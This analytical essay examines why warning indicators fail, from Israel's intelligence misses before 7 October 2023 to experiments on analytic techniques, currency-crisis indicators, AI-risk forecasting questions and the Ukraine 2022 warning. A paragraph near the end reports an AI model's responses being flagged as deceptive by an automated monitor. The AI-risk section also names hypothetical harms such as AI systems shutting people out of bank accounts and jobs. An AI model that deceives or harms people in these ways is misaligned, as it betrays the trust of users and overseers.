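| 1:00 on 7 October | The Shin Bet reports emergency preparations by Hamas, but also signs of restraint |
| About 3:00 | The head of the army's Southern Command hears that Hamas's elite fighters have not disappeared |
| 3:03 | The Shin Bet tells other agencies that the SIM cards and other signs could point to "offensive activity" |
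| About 4:00 | Rank-and-file fighters receive the order to attack, during prayers at mosques |
| 4:30 | The Shin Bet's chief briefs his deputies; a team goes south to prepare for a possible infiltration |
| 6:30 | The attack begins |

Army investigators counted five warning signs that night, including the SIM cards and suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, officers found a plausible explanation for each, usually that the same thing had happened before without an attack. They could also explain the signs together as precautions, because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders. Like Stalin's expectation of an ultimatum, this explanation accounted for nearly everything they were seeing.

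The signs together did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert. The 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division over the holiday stayed at their existing readiness, and 157 of them died in the fighting. Officers also kept the signs from troops in the field because they feared Hamas would notice a reaction and discover how Israel was listening. The investigators concluded that the army could have raised readiness without exposing its sources, and that anyone who had seen all the information would probably have issued an alert.

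That last judgement may partly reflect hindsight. The five signs may not have been independent evidence, since one set of Hamas precautions could have produced them all, and the investigators also found many reassuring signs. Hamas had organised riots at the border on Fridays all summer, but Friday 6 October was so quiet that one intelligence officer had nothing to write in his daily report. Officers took the quiet as good news, even though it departed from the normal pattern.

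### The indicator that never appeared

Southern Command had a list of indicators for a raid from Gaza. Ilnai, who relied partly on unnamed sources, reports that the command and the Gaza Division built it with military intelligence and the Shin Bet. Israeli intelligence regarded SIM activations as an early sign of a limited raid, but the key indicator on the list was a loss of signal from the phones of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, because the compilers expected its fighters to approach the fence through tunnels.

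When the command's intelligence officer heard about the SIM cards, he checked the list and asked whether the phones had vanished. The Shin Bet and Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, told him they had not. He told his commander that Hamas was more alert than usual and he didn't understand why. A few hours later the fighters came above ground, carrying their phones.

The absence of a warning sign is reassuring only if an attack would have produced that sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other signs had raised the chance of an attack to 20%, that the phones vanish before 90% of attacks through the tunnels, and that they never vanish on quiet nights. If every attack uses the tunnels, seeing the phones still on cuts the chance to about 2%. If half of all attacks come above ground, with the phones still on, the chance falls only to about 12%. The compilers had in effect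 assumed that every raid would use the tunnels, so their list was far more reassuring than it should have been.

Published accounts conflict on whether Hamas's activation of SIM cards before the 2023 attack was unusual. The Shin Bet's investigators said that agents discounted the 45 cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. Ilnai reports that Hamas activated far more cards than on earlier occasions, over a wider area and all at once. If the Shin Bet is right, the agents used a sensible baseline and were unlucky, but if Ilnai is right, they overlooked a real change. The Shin Bet had access to the records, but it also had an interest in the account that is less critical of its agents.

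The accounts also conflict about phone monitoring. Ilnai describes close monitoring of the Nukhba, but Ynetnews reports that the army's investigators found Unit 8200 deliberately did not track lower-ranking operatives. Perhaps the services followed only some of the phones. If so, the answer that the fighters had not disappeared was even weaker evidence.

### Three explanations

In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Hanauer and Connell (2024) put much of the blame for Israel's failure to heed warnings in 2023 on senior officers who ignored their juniors. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall". A Unit 8200 sergeant known as V. warned that Hamas was rehearsing the plan and could carry it out when ordered. A lieutenant colonel replied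 that this sounded "imaginary". Lookouts on the border, most of them young women, also reported suspicious activity.

These were real warnings, but strategic ones. V. identified the plan and the capability but not a date, and Ilnai's sources say that on the night itself no intelligence officer in any of the services proposed an alert for a raid. Listening to her could have led to a stronger garrison, which might have mattered more than an alert at 3 a.m. It is harder to say how far her superiors should have trusted junior warnings in general, because nobody has published a count of the false alarms. Hanauer and Connell also criticise the limited use of structured analytic techniques, but Southern Command's indicator list was one such technique, and its users found it reassuring that night.

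Stein focuses on political leaders. In the summer of 2023, the leaders of two intelligence agencies warned that Israel's enemies saw its domestic conflict as weakness and might go to war. Stein argues that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discounted these warnings because they challenged his political priorities. In her account, he had no incentive to question the belief that Hamas was deterred, because that belief suited coalition partners who cared most about the West Bank. Her argument explains well why nobody at the top pressed the analysts on Gaza. It is less helpful in explaining why the Shin Bet's chief did not wake the prime minister on the night before the attack. It is also unclear whether heeding the summer warnings would have protected the south. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, notes that the agencies do not seem to have applied them to Hamas in particular, and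 that the army's head of research expected an attack from the north.

Shapira, a retired colonel in Israeli military intelligence, uses a distinction that Zvi Lanir drew after the 1973 war. A situational surprise is an unexpected move that still fits the victim's basic assumptions, such as a familiar kind of raid on an unexpected date. A fundamental surprise shows that those assumptions were wrong. Shapira classes 7 October as fundamental, because Israel had assumed that Hamas was deterred, that the border barrier would hold and that Israeli intelligence would detect an attack in advance. Hamas leaders had said publicly for years that they meant to attack.

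This seems the best explanation of why the indicator list failed, since its compilers could only list signs of the attacks they imagined. But it is also the hardest to test, because after any disaster one can find an assumption that was wrong. And an officer who is advised to question assumptions still doesn't know which of several hundred to question. As with Stalin's mistake, the remedy is for someone to name in advance what Hamas would be doing if it were no longer deterred.

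Inquiries in 2026 have not settled the matter. Roni Numa, the general investigating the army's handling of Jericho Wall, first spoke publicly in July, while his work was still under way. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), he said the army had failed to realise that it did not understand Hamas. That supports Shapira's argument. He also said some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. The Jerusalem Post's *Englman exceeded authority in October 7 probe, High Court rules* reported that Israel's High Court ruled in June that the state comptroller had exceeded his authority in parts of his investigation. By the third anniversary there was still no state commission of inquiry, according to Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026). Netanyahu has published his own 55-page version of events.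 *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions* (Bergman and Rubovich, 2026) disputes it and reports that the Jericho Wall plan did reach him. Most of the evidence therefore still comes from people and agencies with their own conduct to defend.

### What became of the reforms of 1974

Israel's experience between the two attacks is a fair test of Betts's pessimism, because the country tried hard to learn from 1973. The Agranat Commission, which investigated that war, wanted to end military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates. Regional commands got their own researchers, whose job was to contradict headquarters when they saw something different on the ground. By 2023, according to one of Ilnai's sources, 98% of the intelligence reports reaching Southern Command came from Unit 8200, so the command's officers had little independent basis for disagreeing with headquarters.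 In 2018 the command had turned its indications and warnings department into an "Intelligence Center" and handed collection to the Gaza Division, although some officers objected that warning needs duplication.

The army had even adopted Lanir's ideas. Shapira reports that the search for "relevancy gaps", Lanir's term for mismatches between reality and an organisation's picture of it, had been common in the army's thinking for two decades. Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, complained in 2013 that after the trauma of 1973 the service had concentrated too much on warning of war and its analysts had become hesitant. Within a few years Israeli writers were describing warning of war as less important, because no Arab state seemed likely to start one.

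This fits what Betts called the atrophy of institutional reforms. Officers chose to move collection out of the warning department and to rely on one supplier, and they could have chosen otherwise. But the pressure to make such choices is strong in quiet years, when duplication looks like waste. Fear of speaking up may also outlast a disaster. In August 2026 the October Council, citing soldiers, lookouts and security officials, said that personnel were still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*).

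## What have tests of indicators found?

Case studies of surprise attacks can suggest why indicators fail, but not how often. Measuring how often they fail would require comparing analysts who use an indicator list with similar analysts who do not, or counting how often a sign appears before attacks and in quiet periods. There seems to be no published experiment that makes this comparison. Economists have made such counts for currency crises, but doing so for wars is much harder.

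American intelligence agencies have hardly tried indicators. Artner and colleagues at the research organisation RAND ran a pilot review of 63 intelligence products: 29 CIA assessments, 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Eighteen used some structured technique, and three used indicators, one in each group. The CIA assessment was built around signs that a certain kind of instability was spreading. The other two products put their indicators in an appendix.

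The reviewers thought the papers with structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, whereas the rest mostly assumed that current trends would continue. This is weak evidence, because a paper organised around alternative scenarios is bound to discuss more than one outcome. The reviewers did not check whether the papers turned out to be right, but they mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. They also found that the indicators attached to scenarios were sometimes too general for anyone to detect or measure. They listed whether structured techniques improve warning as an open question, and the agencies did not fund a larger study.

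Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, combined a survey, a review of research and a small experiment. A third of the 80 analysts he surveyed at one American agency said they never used structured techniques. Analysts with training used them more. Time pressure made no significant difference, although many people RAND interviewed had said the techniques took too long. The review looked for evidence on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong support for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. Indicators were not among them. The experiment, with 21 graduate students, supported two narrower findings, that meeting face to face makes groups less creative and that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis.

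### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Of the methods researchers have tested, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the most similar to indicator lists. Its grid is much like the Indicators Validator, which Pherson Associates recommend for choosing indicators, and both depend on diagnosticity. The main difference is that in ACH the analyst fills the grid with evidence already in hand instead of signs to watch for, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

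Early results were mixed. Artner and colleagues describe a 2000 study from the Joint Military Intelligence College in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, asked 24 people to work out what had caused an explosion aboard the battleship *Iowa*. ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. The groups were very small once divided by method and background, so the difference between professionals and others may be due to chance.

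Later experiments were less encouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem with a mathematically correct answer. They found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, and using it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Analysts trained in the method also skipped some of its steps. Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018), apparently using the same 50 analysts, reported that the ACH group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly worse at estimating the probabilities. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, helped much more, cutting the average error by 61%. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not significantly reduce the share of people who showed confirmation bias or were unduly influenced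 by the order in which evidence arrived.

These results are most relevant to the Indicators Validator. They suggest that an analyst can learn to recognise a diagnostic sign and still be poor at turning several signs into a probability. Indicator lists may still be useful, because they are also supposed to direct intelligence collection and stop analysts from changing their minds about what a sign means, and a one-session exercise in which everyone receives the same evidence tests neither purpose. A better experiment would send two groups the same reports over several weeks, give only one group a list, and include some crises that end without an attack.

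### Indicators of currency crises

Economists can score indicators more easily, because many countries publish monthly figures and have had currency crises. Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, studied 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. For each indicator, such as exports or the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for inflation), they set a threshold and treated any month beyond it as a signal. A signal was correct if a crisis followed within 24 months and false if none did. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

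noise-to-signal ratio = (share of quiet months with a signal) ÷ (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

This ratio is the inverse of diagnosticity, so lower is better. The best indicator was a real exchange rate far above its trend, with a ratio of 0.19. It gave a signal in about 25% of pre-crisis months and 5% of quiet ones. Imports had a ratio of 1.16, so their signals were slightly more common in quiet months than in pre-crisis ones.

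A signal from the real exchange rate raised the chance of a crisis within two years from about 28% to 67%. If attacks come in 1 week out of 500, an equally strong warning sign would raise the chance of an attack that week from 0.2% to only about 1%. The currency signal led to a much higher probability because the base rate is high over a two-year window. A finance ministry can use two years' notice that a currency is overvalued, but an army can't stay on full alert for that long.

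Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart chose the thresholds that gave the lowest ratios. The lowest ratio often comes from a strict threshold that misses most pre-crisis months, and the ratio doesn't account for how much harm a missed crisis does compared with a false alarm. They also used the same data to choose the thresholds and to score the indicators, so some of the indicators' apparent success may have been luck.

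In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo tested how three models designed before 1997 would have done if forecasters had relied on them in late 1996, just before the Asian financial crisis. Two of the models gave no useful forecasts. The Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart model was somewhat informative but not reliably better than guessing, and most of its alarms were false. Plausible changes to it improved the results. The comparison is discouraging for military warning, because economists had dozens of crises to learn from and most governments weren't trying to hide their exports, yet the economists' indicators still did much worse on new cases.

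### Asking which signs would change a forecast

When there are few or no past cases, analysts can still ask which signs should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this called conditional trees. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried it on the question of whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and asked each which earlier events would substantially change their estimate. The team then wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers.

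To rank the questions, they used the value of information, a measure of how much uncertainty a person expects an answer to remove. One common form is:

value of information = H(*p*) − *q* × H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × H(*p*₀)

Here *p* is the current estimated probability of the feared event, *q* is the chance that the indicator appears, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the estimates the person would hold if the indicator did or did not appear. H is entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at 50%. Unlike diagnosticity, this measure accounts for how likely the indicator is to appear, so an almost conclusive sign scores badly if few people expect to see it.

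Eight superforecasters rated a shortlist of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that gap was not statistically significant. The popular questions were easy to beat because people had mostly written them out of interest in the subject, not to help predict extinction.

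Individual scores often depended on one person. The top-rated indicator for 2030 was AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections, travel or jobs. On average, the superforecasters expected learning whether this had happened to remove 3.55% of their uncertainty about extinction, but one of them expected it to remove 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half the risk they saw was in futures where the event happens. Without this respondent, the average would be about 0.5%, still higher than the average for any of the popular questions.

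A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, preferred different indicators. They thought the most informative question was whether, by 2070, a highly capable AI system would have passed tests of alignment with human intentions. They expected the answer to remove 14.7% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.4% for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored an earlier contest on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall, so past accuracy is little help in choosing between such groups.

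The larger problem is that the method measures what people expect would change their minds, so it can't show that an indicator is valid. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as questions are settled, starting in 2030, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public forecasting series, includes the four indicators rated most informative and runs until 2100.

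One of the other rated indicators may already have appeared. The answer to the question about deceptive AI is yes if, by 2030, a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. In September 2024, a month after the study came out, OpenAI reported that an automated monitor had flagged about 0.8% of a sample of responses from its new o1-preview model as deceptive. That seems to meet the literal wording. But the expert who suggested the indicator had imagined a system doing something bad after its release, followed by an investigation that ruled out a mistake. The superforecasters had said that a yes would, on average, roughly triple their estimate of extinction risk. A small percentage in a technical report is very unlikely to have had that effect.

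*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured real changes of opinion, using 293 questions from Polymarket, a betting website whose prices serve as rough probabilities. For each question, eight AI models read up to ten news articles and proposed one event that might be settled within a particular 30-day period. The score was how far the question's price moved from the day before the event was settled to the day after. To give a rough sense of scale, the last column of the table shows how far a market would have to move from 50% to earn each score.

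| Moment at which the price change is measured | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| When the best model's indicator was settled | 0.016 | to about 57% |
| At random | 0.007 | to about 55% |
| At the largest price movement, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to about 71% |

Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Newer models may do better, since models with greater general ability scored higher. No method could reach the hindsight score, because some of the largest movements came from noise or from events nobody could have anticipated.

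Small differences in wording could greatly change an indicator's score. In one market, traders bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model proposed as an indicator that the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another proposed that a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved sharply when the police arrested two men, so the first indicator scored 0.135. The charges came four days later, when most traders had already taken the arrests into account, and the second scored 0.002. People who compile warning lists face the same choice, because a stricter indicator is less ambiguous but may appear only after people already know most of what they could learn from it.

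### Did every surprise attack succeed?

For wars, the closest thing to a score is the historical record, which looks very bad for defenders. Quillette's *Israel's Perfect Failure*, an essay on the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, goes further than Azar Gat's list of twentieth-century cases. It asserts that every time an attacker has sought surprise at the outbreak of war since 1939, "it succeeded".

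Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a difficult case for this claim. In early December 2021, American officials told the *Washington Post* that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in the new year. In late January, officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. This was a better sign than troop movements for telling an invasion from an exercise, because exercises require much less blood. On 11 February the White House said an invasion could begin at any time. A week later President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv within days.

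Russia did seek surprise, denying any plan to invade and announcing in mid-February that some troops were going home. It had some success. French military intelligence thought an invasion was unlikely because it would cost Russia too much. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy, and many Ukrainians did not expect an assault on the capital. But Russia did not surprise the American or British governments, and Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and mobile air defences shortly before the first strikes.

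Quillette's "every" seems too strong, at least for strategic surprise, though a single exception is little evidence of how often warning works. Someone could argue that an attacker with such a visible army cannot have been seeking surprise, but the German build-up before Barbarossa, one of the essay's own examples, was also too large to hide. Someone could also argue that surprising some of the people in Kyiv is enough, but by that standard almost every invasion achieves surprise, because somebody always doubts that the attack will come.

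The Ukraine warning is also unusually easy to score because it failed to prevent the war. The American government published its intelligence partly to deter Putin. If he had called off the invasion, nobody outside Moscow could have been sure he had ever meant to go ahead, and many people would have remembered the warning as a false alarm.

Prevention can distort a whole record in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments plan 100 attacks and the targets raise an alert before 60 of them, so the true hit rate is 60%. The table shows what a historian would find if some attackers gave up because of the alerts and left no trace of their plans.

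| Alerted attackers who give up | Attacks after an alert | Attacks without an alert | Apparent hit rate | Apparent false alarms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| Half | 30 | 40 | 43% | 30 |
| All | 0 | 40 | 0% | 60 |

In the last row, the warning system has prevented 60 wars, but the historian concludes that it has never worked. Archives can reveal abandoned plans, but they may not establish why an attack never came, as with Egypt in May 1973.

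Counting the quiet periods is no easier, because the historian has to decide how long a warning remains valid. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then announced that they were leaving. That build-up was a false alarm if a warning expires after a month, but a correct warning if it lasts 24 months, the window Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart used for currencies.

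A test of indicators should also compare the periods before attacks with other tense periods in which war seemed possible but did not come. Including decades of peace between Norway and Sweden would make troop movements look like an excellent indicator, because false alarms would be rare, but it wouldn't help anyone interpret troop movements on Ukraine's border. To study the tense periods without war, a historian would need to know what analysts could see each week and which indicators they would have marked as present. Intelligence services rarely publish such records, and they have less reason to keep them when no war follows.
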